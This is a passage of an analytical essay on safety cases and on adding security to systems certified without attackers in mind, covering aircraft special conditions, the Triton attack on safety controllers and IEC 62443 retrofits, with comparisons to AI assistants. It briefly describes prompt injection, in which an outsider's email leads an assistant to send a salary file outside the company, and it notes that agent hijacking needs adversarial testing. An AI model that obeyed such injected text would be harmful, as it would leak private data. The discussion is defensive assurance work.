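The worked example is the control system of a nuclear reactor, which must respond within five seconds. Two kinds of evidence supported the claim that it does. An analysis of the program code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. Then the analysis tool turned out to have a flaw. This cast doubt on the analysis results and therefore on the 2.7-second claim. It also threatened the five-second claim, but the tests still supported that one with time to spare. The engineer could have accepted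 a weaker argument or removed the affected part of it, but the sensible repair was to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, only the claim about the analysis would need rewording.

The example has a different outcome if the challenge is an attacker who can choose the system's inputs. The tests timed only the inputs that the testers tried, and an attacker may find one that takes longer. The code analysis searches for the slowest path through the program, whatever input leads there, so it still holds if the tool is sound and nobody alters the program. The tests supported the claim when the analysis tool was faulty, but an attacker would defeat them. Kelly and McDermid recommend safety margins and diverse evidence to help a case withstand change. Both are good advice, but once someone is choosing the inputs, the owner has to check again which evidence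 is still independent.

### What a defeater can hit

A doubt can strike a safety case in three places, according to the classification in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). The email assistant can supply an example of each:

- **A claim.** An outsider's message gets the assistant to send a salary file to an outside address. The claim that it sends information only to people entitled to it is now false. This is a rebutting defeater.
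- **Evidence.** The company learns that several people could edit the log of the trial. The 20,000 clean results may not be what the assistant really did. This is an undermining defeater.
- **An inference.** Outsiders can now write in, so the trial no longer supports a claim about next year's mail. This is an undercutting defeater.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a widely used approach to safety cases, has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting. Treating inadequate evidence separately is useful here because each problem needs a different repair. If a log is doubtful, the company can repeat the trial. If the inference has failed, repeating the trial won't help, and the company needs a different kind of evidence. If the claim is false, the company has to change the system or claim less.

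Adding attackers to the threat model mostly undercuts a safety case, meaning that it casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the safety claim without showing that the claim is false. When a company first lets its assistant read mail from outsiders, for example, nobody has yet shown that the assistant leaks anything. A successful attack would rebut the claim that it doesn't, and a real attacker may be the first to find one. *Assurance 2.0* compares defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case, to the hazards of a physical system, which engineers are expected to look for. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that people outside the developer do part of the looking, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

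The same work examines a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which must hold, and finds that 95% confidence in the overall claim requires 99.3% confidence in each component. If attackers reduced confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the overall claim would fall to about 77%, assuming the components are independent.

Records of dismissed doubts are useful too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that a safety team document the assumptions behind its judgement of each defeater, so that reviewers can reopen the question if the context changes. If the email company had written "prompt injection: dismissed, because only staff can write to the assistant", anyone who later proposed opening the mailbox would have known to revisit that judgement. Without such a record, someone has to remember the assumption. Safety engineers at a workshop described in the SCSC Newsletter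 (2025) said that safety cases tend not to change once a project has finalised them.

### The method on a vehicle with a neural network

In guidance published by the University of York, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed a research vehicle, a modified Yamaha golf cart intended as a taxi on private property. The vehicle used a neural network to detect people and vehicles in camera images, with a laser distance sensor (LIDAR) as a cross-check. The team applied the preliminary risk analysis, the fourth of the assessment's seven steps, to the interfaces around the machine-learned components.

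The team used a hazard and operability study (Hazop), in which engineers ask what would happen if each flow of data were missing or wrong. To cover security, the team added malicious acts to the possible causes. For example, a hardware failure or someone tampering with the lens could result in "no image" from the camera, and either could make the cart stop when it should not. The existing protections were the LIDAR cross-check and checks before each test. The team recommended two more, one to detect a dead camera feed and one to assess image quality.

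The 2013 remark about hazards holds up well in this row. Tampering adds a second cause but leaves the hazard unchanged, and the new diagnostics help with both causes. But a neural network can also fail on a good image. Bloomfield and colleagues report an example from the project's own laboratory tests, with no attacker involved. When the testers put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, the network often identified the whole panel as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the car. The camera feed was live and there is no reason to think the image was poor, so neither diagnostic would have raised an alarm.

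The team concluded that attackers who could modify the inputs or outputs of the machine-learned components were a credible threat. A camera's input is whatever is in front of it, so an attacker may not need to touch the vehicle's electronics. This broadens the threat model for the camera, which looks fairly easy to protect based on the "no image" row.

The same tests also show how a fix for accidental errors can fail against an attacker. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single braking instruction then forced it to a complete stop. The testers proposed that the cart respond only after several braking signals in a row. This is a reasonable fix for stray errors, which rarely repeat from one moment to the next. But an object placed to deceive the cart stays there and can produce as many signals in a row as the rule requires. The wording of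 the safety case's claim that "the cart rarely stops without cause" would not change, but the evidence for it would cover only accidental errors.

This work tests the hazard analysis more than the safety case as a whole. The cart was a research vehicle not built to automotive standards, and the team completed only one of the seven steps on it. The team warns that developers of autonomous systems may get the functions working first and add assurance and security later, which makes the safety case particularly hard to build. It advises them to assess early whether adding security later is feasible.

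### Joint arguments for safety and security

The 2013 analysis puts safety and security into one tree. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a non-profit system safety association, took a different approach in its March 2025 guidance, *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security*. The guidance addresses how to structure a joint argument. Engineers had little advice on this, although they already had general principles and some standards that require safety and security teams to interact.

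The Club's guidance applies the Safety-Security Assurance Framework of Johnson and Kelly (2019). They argue that most attempts at a unified method ignore obstacles such as mismatched processes and different uses of the same words, and that industry has not widely adopted any such method. Under their framework, safety and security engineers keep their own methods and arguments, and exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. In the pump example, the security team would have to tell the safety team that one maintenance connection reaches both the alarm and the flow limiter. The safety team would then withdraw its claim that the two fail independently.

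This approach is attractive to an owner with an old safety case, who can keep the case and build a security argument next to it. The danger is that one team never shares a fact the other needs. A single tree makes a shared connection harder to overlook, but requires people from two disciplines to agree on every branch. The evidence for the framework is modest so far. Johnson reports that a partial evaluation on case studies showed "some utility" in modelling the links between the two fields and finding organisational gaps.

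The guidance also doesn't yet explain how to make the hardest decisions, which involve trade-offs between safety and security, such as whether a nurse should need a password. It tells system owners where to record the disagreement, but SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* lists the evaluation of risk, including these trade-offs, as work in progress. Practical examples are scarce as well. In November 2025, the UK government's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) said there were still no model tools or practices for combining safety and human-factors work with Secure by Design, the approach of building security in from the start.

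## Aircraft: security conditions added to certified designs

For almost twenty years, aviation regulators have been adding security requirements to approvals that did not account for attackers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first did so in 2007 for the Boeing 787, then a new design, and did so in June 2026 for the Boeing 757, which first flew in 1982. In both cases the FAA left its ordinary safety rules unchanged and added a few sentences to the requirements for that aircraft, though meeting them can take a great deal of work.

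### Electronic attacks and other sabotage

Aviation's term for a cyberattack that could affect an aircraft is intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI). The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) takes its definition of IUEI from RTCA, a US aviation standards body. The definition covers any event that could affect the aircraft and results from a person accessing, using, disclosing, blocking, disrupting, altering or destroying information or the aircraft's system interfaces without authorization. It includes malware and the effects of outside systems on the aircraft.

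The definition excludes physical attacks, including electromagnetic jamming. Other federal agencies handle sabotage such as contaminating fuel or cutting wire bundles. The FAA also excludes attacks that do not affect safety. It leaves the theft of passengers' card numbers from a cabin payment device to other rules, unless the device also provides a way into systems that the aircraft needs to fly safely.

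The boundary of the definition can be awkward for satellite navigation. The definition excludes jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the GPS signal. It seems to include faking the signal, because this gives the aircraft false data and the FAA lists GPS data among the possible sources of vulnerability. The distinction might not matter to a pilot, who loses a reliable position in both cases.

### Why the older rules left attackers out

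Under the classical rules, engineers list the ways an aircraft's systems can fail, grade each failure by its effect on the flight, and show that the worse failures are rarer. A failure with a "major" effect must happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one less than about once in a billion. Engineers calculate how often a failure will happen from the failure rates of components and the number of independent things that would have to go wrong together. This method cannot account for sabotage, which has no failure rate.

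For a long time this hardly mattered, because outsiders had no electronic route to the systems that fly the aircraft. The rules assumed that these systems were isolated and their inputs therefore benign, which was largely true.

The FAA (2007) described the 787's networks as three domains: one for flight control and navigation, one for the airline's business, and one for passengers' entertainment and internet access. Outsiders might be able to reach the first two, which earlier aircraft had kept isolated, through satellite links, wireless systems and the internet. Airlines could also send new software to the aircraft electronically. The FAA concluded that neither its regulations nor its safety assessment methods dealt with unauthorised access from outside.

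### Special conditions since the 787

The FAA's remedy was a special condition, a rule that applies to a single design. The agency issues one when the ordinary rules have no adequate standard for a novel feature. The 787's two-sentence condition on outside access required Boeing to protect the two sensitive domains from unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including any access that maintenance might open up. Boeing also had to identify and assess security threats and put protections in place against "all adverse impacts on safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". Continued airworthiness means that the aircraft stays safe to fly throughout its service life. The FAA wrote a separate condition for the connection between the passengers' network and those two domains.

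Airbus's objections to the draft are still among the clearest statements of the problem. Airbus argued that a duty to "ensure" protection could mean allowing no vulnerabilities, a standard that only an aircraft with no outside communication could meet for its whole life. It also asked what criteria would decide which vulnerabilities were acceptable, if any were. The FAA answered that assessors might have to judge them case by case. It declined to set a level of assurance because the right level depended on the aircraft's network, its access points and the threats to each.

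In another objection, Airbus pointed out that the draft asked Boeing to minimise the likelihood of certain outcomes, but nobody had defined likelihood for an attack. A reader could infer that the limit for "major" failures, one in 100,000, applied, because the draft described the outcomes in similar words. Airbus thought that figure might be irrelevant, since an attack could have worse consequences than the draft described. The FAA adopted parts of Airbus's alternative wording, and the final condition does not mention likelihood.

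Since then, according to the FAA's 2024 proposal, the agency has issued security conditions for every new airliner project and every relevant design change, including 68 from 2013 through 2022. Each takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs the agency an average of $13,498, which is very little compared with the cost of certifying an aircraft. The FAA had no figures for what applicants spend. A bigger drawback is that conditions written project by project can become inconsistent with one another and with those of other countries.

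The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had also been using special conditions, but in 2020 it decided to move their content into its general certification rules (EASA, *Aircraft cybersecurity*, 2020). In August 2024 the FAA proposed to do the same for large aircraft, engines and propellers. On 1 June 2026 Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. Six weeks later, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described the rule as proposed. Until the FAA finishes the rule, it will keep issuing individual conditions to owners of older aircraft who want new network connections.

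### The Boeing 757-200 in 2026

On 20 March 2025 Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, the approval for modifying a certified design, to install a new digital architecture in the Boeing 757-200. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), the architecture could connect to airline networks, wireless devices, the internet, satellite services, and electronic flight bags, the tablets on which pilots keep charts and manuals. It could link these to networks, systems and databases that were previously isolated on the 757, some of which perform functions needed for the aircraft's safe operation and maintenance.

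The FAA was worried about viruses and worms, sabotage, and mistakes by authorised users. It added three conditions to the certification basis, which is the set of rules that the design has to meet:

1. Honeywell must protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including through openings that maintenance creates.
2. Honeywell must identify and assess the security threats and put effective protections in place against all adverse effects on safety, functionality and continued airworthiness.
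3. Honeywell must give the operator procedures for keeping the aircraft airworthy, and these must cover later modifications that could affect the approved safeguards.

The first two are close to the sentences the FAA wrote for the 787. The agency did not ask for comments before issuing them, because several earlier rounds of public comment on the same substance had drawn no substantive response.

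| Part of the 757's approval | Effect of the change |
| --- | --- |
| Existing certification rules | Still apply, and Honeywell must show that the modified aircraft meets them |
| Isolation of the older electronics | No longer true, so condition 1 requires protection in its place |
| Analysis of what could go wrong | Now has to include deliberate threats, under condition 2 |
| Maintenance procedures | Gain security tasks, under condition 3 |
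| Later modifications | The operator has to check whether they weaken the safeguards |
| Wings, engines and handling | No new requirement from these conditions |

The security conditions are a patch to the existing safety argument. The FAA says they establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards, so the top-level claim stays the same and new security claims are added beneath it. Unrelated work, such as proving that the wings are strong enough, does not have to be repeated.

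The patch depends heavily on a new claim that the protections keep outsiders away from the old systems. If they do, those systems receive the same kinds of signals as before, and decades of tests and service records are still relevant. But an attacker who gets through can send the old equipment inputs that its designers never considered, and its record is little evidence of how it will respond to them. Condition 2 therefore requires Honeywell to trace each possible attack past the new box, as far into the aircraft as it could go.

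Condition 1 for the 757 uses the term "external", which the FAA told Airbus in 2007 meant external to the aircraft. On that reading, condition 1 does not cover a passenger with a laptop, although condition 2 is broad enough to do so. In the 2024 proposal, the FAA explicitly expects designs to protect against unauthorised access from inside the aircraft as well as outside. Chemical Facility Security News remarks that the 757 conditions are less extensive than the proposed rule.

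A special condition specifies what the applicant must achieve but not how to demonstrate it. In the process GAO describes, the applicant proposes a method, carries out a risk assessment, and then tests the protections on a prototype. FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture, the test plans and the results. If the protections depend on action by the airline, the airline must also run a network security programme for the aircraft, with access controls and incident response plans.

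### Europe's risk assessment, step by step

RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE have published guidance on the assessment itself, as equivalent documents under two sets of numbers. DO-326 (ED-202 in Europe) sets out the process, DO-356 (ED-203) the methods, and DO-355 (ED-204) the work needed after the aircraft enters service. EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) contains AMC 20-42, which accepts these documents as a way of complying with the European rules and summarises the assessment in a few pages. (AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance", and an applicant may propose another.)

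In an invented example, an airline wants its pilots' tablets to send route and weight data straight to the flight computer, where the pilots used to type the data in. The assessment would go as follows:

1. **Describe the security environment.** The assessors record who handles the tablets, which networks they join, and what they are assuming about outside organisations, such as the company that supplies the route data.
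2. **Identify the assets.** These include the flight computer, its databases and the data on the tablets.
3. **Identify the attack paths.** An attacker might reach the flight computer through a stolen tablet, the supplier or the wireless link.
4. **Assess the safety consequences.** A wrong weight could lead the crew to use the wrong take-off speed, which is much more serious than a tablet that won't connect.
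5. **Evaluate the level of threat, given the existing protections.** The crew may compare the figures with a paper load sheet, for example, so an attacker would have to falsify both.
6. **Decide whether each risk is acceptable.** This combines the severity of the consequences with the difficulty of the attack. If a risk is acceptable, the applicant writes a justification that includes how to keep it acceptable. If not, the applicant adds a protection and evaluates how well it works.
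7. **Repeat step 6** until every residual risk, the risk left after all the protections are in place, is acceptable.

The system should end up with no identifiable vulnerabilities, or none that an attacker can use to cause an unacceptable effect. This is a modest claim, because whether a vulnerability counts as "identifiable" depends on how well somebody looked. EASA asks applicants to verify protections through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests, but asks for tests from an adversary's point of view only "when necessary". CAISI's agent-hijacking results suggest that AI systems would nearly always need such tests.

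The threshold also depends on the kind of aircraft. EASA notes that a threat with a major safety effect may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat, but the same safety risk may be acceptable on a large helicopter.

### Difficulty of attack in place of failure probability

The assessment departs from classical safety engineering at step 6. It keeps the familiar severity scale but replaces how often something breaks with how hard it is to break on purpose. Assessors can investigate what skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access an attack would need, but they have no data for estimating how many people will try it next year.

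An engineer who treats an attack's difficulty grade as a failure probability will misjudge the risk. Suppose a fleet flies a million hours a year and some component fails once in 100,000 hours. The airline will see about ten failures a year, scattered across the fleet, and can plan for them. An attack that exploits a flaw in the same component may not happen for a decade, and then may hit many aircraft in one week because they all share the flaw.

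Like the infusion pump's alarm and flow limiter, two barriers against attack may not be independent, even if they share no connection. Suppose each barrier stops 99 out of 100 attackers. An attacker who gets past the first is probably unusually skilled or well equipped and may well get past the second, so close to one in 100 attackers could get past both.

Attacks also become easier over time. One that needed an expert last year may need only a downloaded program this year, whereas publishing an article about a metal part does not make it more likely to crack. The risk of an attack can therefore become unacceptable even if the aircraft and its software stay the same.

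EASA gives the approval holder a continuing duty to assess the impact of new threats that earlier assessments did not foresee. If a threat is unacceptable, the holder should promptly tell the operators and the authority what they need to do about it. Operators should report security incidents to the designer, and when the designer hears of any fault in service, it should consider whether an attacker caused it. An attack mistaken for a random fault will also distort the reliability records.

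There is little evidence to check these judgements against. GAO wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft. It is hard to say how much the special conditions contributed to this, because nobody knows how many capable people have attempted an attack. EASA acknowledged the difficulty in 2020, saying that monitoring its new rules would require the number of attempted attacks and the results of regular testing, and that it could not list every indicator in advance.

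### Small changes to aircraft with no security record

The 757 project was a large change that clearly involved security. Many changes are much smaller, and engineers decide how much work each one needs by using change impact analysis, which means tracing the parts of a design and its approval that a change affects. They list what they are changing directly, then what else the change might affect, and classify the change by its risk. Minor changes need much less new evidence than substantial ones.

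Security did not fit into this procedure well. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, explained the problem in its *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report*. DO-326A, the version then in use, based what the applicant had to submit on the product's "threat condition". A threat condition is the security counterpart of a failure condition. It describes what would happen to the aircraft if an attack succeeded, and how serious that would be. Engineers therefore had to know the threat condition before they could work out how much analysis the change needed, but it may never have been written down for an aircraft whose approval did not consider security.

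Suppose an airline replaces a unit that records engine data with a newer model that sends the data over a mobile network while the aircraft is parked. If the recorder fails, a mechanic collects the data by hand, so the change looks minor on ordinary safety grounds. For security, the engineer also has to consider what an attacker in control of the recorder could do next. This may already be documented for a recently certified aircraft, but on an older one the engineer has to trace the connections back to the equipment that feeds the recorder, which could include the engine controllers. AIA warns that the assessment can extend in this way beyond the changed system to upstream systems that an attack could spread to.

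The trace may be short, because many older airliners use data lines that carry signals in only one direction. If the recorder can receive data from the engine controller but cannot send any back, the engineer can stop tracing there. But someone has to confirm this for the particular aircraft, including anything earlier owners installed. Kelly and McDermid's method has the same difficulty with unrecorded assumptions.

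According to AIA, European guidance since EASA's 2020 decision has been that any change introducing a potential for unauthorised electronic access should count as major, whether or not the aircraft's original approval covered security.

AIA gave its proposals to the joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee that was revising the standard. AIA wanted guidance that would work for aircraft with no earlier security analysis and would scale the effort to the size of the change. The revision, DO-326B in the US, appeared in Europe in October 2024 as EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), or ED-202B. It improves the discussion of the security process and of change impact analysis, and adds a change impact questionnaire. The questionnaire should help an engineer notice early that a recorder classed as a minor change has a mobile connection, but it can't supply the security analysis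 that a forty-year-old aircraft lacks.

### Port locks and messages that anyone can fake

Some weaknesses can be fixed locally and cheaply. In January 2025, Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) ordered owners of certain Bombardier Global business jets to fit locking features to network interfaces, under the heading "Unsecured maintenance ports". The FAA sent a similar order to US owners that July and extended it to everyone in February 2026 through *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026). According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that the order affected 1,313 aircraft in the US at $887 each, about $1.2 million in total.

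The attacker needs physical access to the aircraft but would do the harm electronically, so the attack the lock addresses is a borderline case under the IUEI definition. The lock is a compensating control, a protection outside a component that makes up for one the component lacks. The network behind the port is no more secure than before, and there is no obvious reason to repeat any tests of the flight software. Even so, the repair took years to reach every aircraft. Bombardier issued its first instructions for fitting the locks in July 2022, and the US deadline was 4 September 2026.

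Other weaknesses are in shared systems, so the owner of one aircraft can't repair them. A second GAO report from September 2026, also titled *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), found that attackers could intercept or fake the text messages that pilots and controllers exchange, because of limits in how the applications confirm a sender's identity, encrypt data and structure messages. A false message cancelling a flight's clearance could cause delays or safety problems. Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026) identifies the two systems as ACARS and CPDLC. Both date from before modern security safeguards became common, according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026).

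In its comments on the 787, Airbus cited ACARS as an example of an existing communication system with no security requirements, and asked whether manufacturers should treat such systems as untrusted. The FAA replied that applicants should evaluate each outside connection and its vulnerabilities, and made no changes. Nineteen years later, GAO recommended that the FAA plan stronger authentication, and the FAA agreed to all nine of the report's recommendations. An airline can't solve this problem by itself, because an aircraft that accepted only digitally signed messages would reject genuine instructions from every ground station that didn't yet sign them.

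The collision-avoidance system TCAS II has a similar problem. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, issues instructions to climb or descend. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on two weaknesses in it. In a laboratory, false radio signals could make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and possibly trigger an instruction to the pilots. The agency had no fix for this weakness but thought an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. An attacker could use the other weakness to disable the instructions, but newer equipment does not have it.

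When pilots can't trust a shared system, they need another source of information to fly safely. In 2022, false satellite navigation signals near Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). Pilots adjusted their routes using ground-based navigation and radar guidance, which gave them a position that didn't depend on the false signals. Someone analyzing only a single aircraft's networks could easily have missed how much these older aids mattered.

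### Machine learning on board

The definition of IUEI fits some attacks on machine learning poorly. Suppose a future aircraft uses a neural network to recognise runway markings through a camera, and somebody paints marks that make it misjudge the runway. The attacker has not accessed a computer network or altered any data. Read literally, the definition probably excludes this as a physical attack, although the failure happens inside the software. The research vehicle's camera was vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

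Aviation's standards for machine learning are newer than its security standards. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that begins to turn the agency's guidance on trustworthy AI into formal specifications. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, covers the process for developing and certifying machine-learned components.

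A development process of this kind mostly checks whether the training and test data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. This is useful, but it doesn't cover attackers unless the applicant must also search for adversarial inputs. Applicants may rely on AMC 20-42 for that search, but its terms fit intrusions into aircraft systems better than scenery that misleads a model.

### Where AI models differ from aircraft

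When the email company opened its mailbox, it connected a previously isolated system to outsiders, as the owner did in the Honeywell project. In both cases, the old approval no longer covered how people would use the system. Under the European guidance on changes, a change is major if it creates a new route for unauthorised access. A similar rule would have required the email company to assess the assistant before the first outside message arrived. AI developers could adopt such a rule fairly easily.

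The aircraft protections are harder to copy. Aircraft designers can put a barrier between the passengers' internet connection and the flight controls because the flight controls don't need anything from that connection. An email assistant, however, has to read incoming messages to do its job, including hostile ones that arrive through the proper channel from people who are allowed to write. The attack therefore begins without any unauthorised access. The company can't block all outside text without undoing the change it wanted to make.

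This also affects how much of the old evidence still applies. The records of the 757's older systems remain valid if an effective barrier shields those systems from attackers, but the email assistant has no part that is shielded from hostile text, because the same model reads that text and decides which messages to send.

Attackers can also practise far more easily on a model. Attacking an aircraft's networks requires the right equipment and access to them, and a failed attempt may leave traces. Someone practising on their own copy of the email assistant has neither problem. An estimate of how difficult an attack is might therefore hold for only a few weeks for a model, compared with several years for an aircraft.

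Finally, regulators can identify the aircraft that need repair. The Bombardier directive lists them by serial number, and an owner who ignores it may not legally fly the aircraft. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, which is faster than fitting 1,313 sets of locks. But once people have downloaded a model to their own machines, the developer usually has no list of the copies and no way to stop their use.

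## Industrial control: protecting equipment that cannot be redesigned

The owner of a refinery or a power station often has to leave old equipment as it is and add protection around it, whereas an airline can replace electronics while an aircraft is in the hangar. Industrial engineers have a standard procedure for adding this protection, and several attacks since 2017 give some idea of how well such protection works.

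### Why old controllers stay in service

An industrial controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. Engineers call these controllers, along with their networks and operators' screens, operational technology (OT). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2024) notes in its security standard for plant owners that such systems can last more than twenty years, and that many contain hardware and software that are no longer supported. Replacing a working controller means stopping production, rewriting the control program and testing everything again. If the controller has a safety function, somebody also has to approve it again.

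The protocols, the message formats that controllers use, last just as long. A typical message contains an address, a command code and a value. Messages in many older protocols contain no proof of who sent them, so the controller carries out any message in the right format. This was reasonable when the only sender was an operator's panel at the other end of a cable in a locked building. The isolated-system form of the benign-input assumption is built into the equipment.

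In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on why owners still use these protocols. The agency had interviewed owners and operators about what motivates them to secure their communications and what stops them, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying that secure versions have been available for over two decades. Owners hold back partly because of cost and fear of outages, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. The fear is understandable, since a controller that checks credentials may reject a genuine stop command if its credential has expired.

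### The Triton attack on safety controllers

Many hazardous plants have two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and the other, the safety instrumented system, stops it if a pressure or temperature passes a safe limit. In 2017 attackers installed malware known as Triton on the Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A US indictment alleges that they designed it to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal (Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*).

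The plant shut down twice. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) gives the account of Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown. Each outage lasted about a week. In June the attack affected one controller. Engineers examined the machinery but did not look for an intruder, and they attributed the shutdown to a malfunction. In August the attack affected six controllers, and this time investigators found the attackers' tools on an engineer's workstation.

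TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate No. 968/EZ 105.06/06* (2006) approved version 10.2.1 of the Tricon controllers for uses up to safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels. At that level, a safety function that rarely has to act may fail on at most one demand in 1,000. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* lists versions 10.0 to 10.4 as affected. That range includes the certified version, but the Saudi plant may have had a different version within it.

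TÜV Rheinland had approved the Tricon before, and this round focused on two new input and output modules. The inspectors reviewed the product's development process, reliability calculations, electrical safety and resistance to interference. The manufacturer also examined representative faults, some by deliberately inserting them. In every case the system either detected the fault or shut down safely. The certificate lists standards for functional safety, burners and fire alarms, among others, but none for security.

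An attacker also undermines the reliability calculation. The Tricon's three channels vote, so one faulty channel can't decide the outcome. The calculation was based on the assumption that 1% of accidental failures would have a cause common to several channels. But an attacker who loads the same altered program into all three channels makes them fail together every time.

### What the shutdowns showed

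The attack failed because the attackers made mistakes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which caused an anomaly that several controllers detected. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* adds that a check on the application code in redundant units triggered the shutdown.

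The part of the design that TÜV Rheinland had examined worked as intended. Inconsistent code is a fault whatever its cause, and the controller responded by going to its safe state. But malware without the bug would not have produced that fault. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that Triton can cause the damage it did not cause in the plant. The two shutdowns are therefore very weak evidence that the Tricon resists attack, although they are good evidence that it handles faults well.

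Schneider Electric's service record for the Tricon has the same limitation. The company advertises more than a billion hours of operation "with no failure on demand", but nearly all of those hours come from plants where nobody was tampering with the controllers. The Triton attack doesn't contradict the claim, because the controllers did shut the plant down.

Each controller has a physical key switch that could have stopped the malware even after the attackers reached the safety network. According to ICS-CERT, the malware could install itself only with the key in the "PROGRAM" position. Schneider Electric had already instructed owners never to leave the key there and to keep the safety network isolated. Jeffries and colleagues found that the plant had not separated the network properly and had left the controllers open to reprogramming. Gutmanis said the plant's architecture was secure on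 paper, but the boundary between its office and plant networks was poorly configured.

A safety case for this plant could have cited the manufacturer's instructions and still been wrong. To support a claim that nobody can reprogram the controllers, the owner needs a record that someone checked the key positions. The FBI recommends auditing the keys regularly and displaying an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the programming position.

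### Security in the functional safety standards

The 2006 certificate used the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which applies the same principles to the process industries. The IEC has since added security to both standards. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. If such an action is reasonably foreseeable, they should also analyse the security threats.

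The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, has firmer requirements. The plant's owner must carry out a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, and the design must be resilient against the risks it identifies. Neither standard explains in detail how to do this, but both refer to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

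### The IEC 62443 retrofit

An owner applying IEC 62443 to an existing plant goes through five steps:

1. **Divide the plant into zones.** A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs. Safety controllers should have a zone of their own.
2. **Control the conduits.** A conduit is a path for communication between zones. A cable is an obvious one, but a maintenance laptop or a memory stick also carries data from one zone to another.
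3. **Set a target security level.** Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, level 3 covers sophisticated attackers who know industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources.
4. **Compare the target with what the equipment can do.** Its capability level is the level it can reach with its own features, correctly configured.
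5. **Close the gap with compensating controls.** The owner adds protections outside the equipment until the zone as a whole reaches the target.

Like aviation's risk assessment, this procedure grades attackers by their means and does not estimate how often they will attack. The security levels are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels, which also run from 1 to 4 but measure the probability of accidental failure. A high rating on one scale does not imply a high rating on the other.

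TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate 968/CSA 1000.01/23* (2023) certifies the security of the Tricon's successor, the Tricon CX, at capability level 1. The group behind Triton would belong at level 3 or 4, so a plant worried about it needs additional protection outside the controller. The certificate is valid only for products identical to the one tested. By September 2025 its appendix covered seven versions, with nine separate test reports. AI developers who update a model every few weeks would find that pace of re-testing demanding.

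In the 2024 edition of part 2-1, on owners' security programmes, the IEC accepts that the programme for most legacy systems will meet only some of the requirements. For example, an owner can't install security patches on a controller if nobody supports its software any longer. The owner needs a policy for this situation, which may include compensating measures. This is realistic, but it limits what an owner can claim by following the standard. A policy for unpatched controllers shows that someone has considered the gap, but the owner still needs evidence that the compensating measures work.

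### A controller behind a filtering gateway

In a hypothetical example, a small waterworks has a 25-year-old controller that runs a pump adding disinfectant to drinking water. Each message to the controller consists of a one-byte command code and a two-byte value, and the controller does not verify the sender.

The owner puts the controller and pump in one zone, the operators' screens in a second and the office computers in a third. The only permanent conduit into the dosing zone is a cable from the operators' screens. The owner sets a target of level 2 for the zone. The controller can't identify senders at all, so it falls short even of level 1 on that point. The owner therefore installs a gateway on the cable. It checks cryptographically that each message comes from the operators' station, then applies these rules:

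| Message | Gateway's rule |
| --- | --- |
| Read the flow, read the tank level | Pass |
| Start or stop the pump | Pass, with at most four starts an hour |
| Set the dosing rate | Pass if the value is from 10 to 40 |
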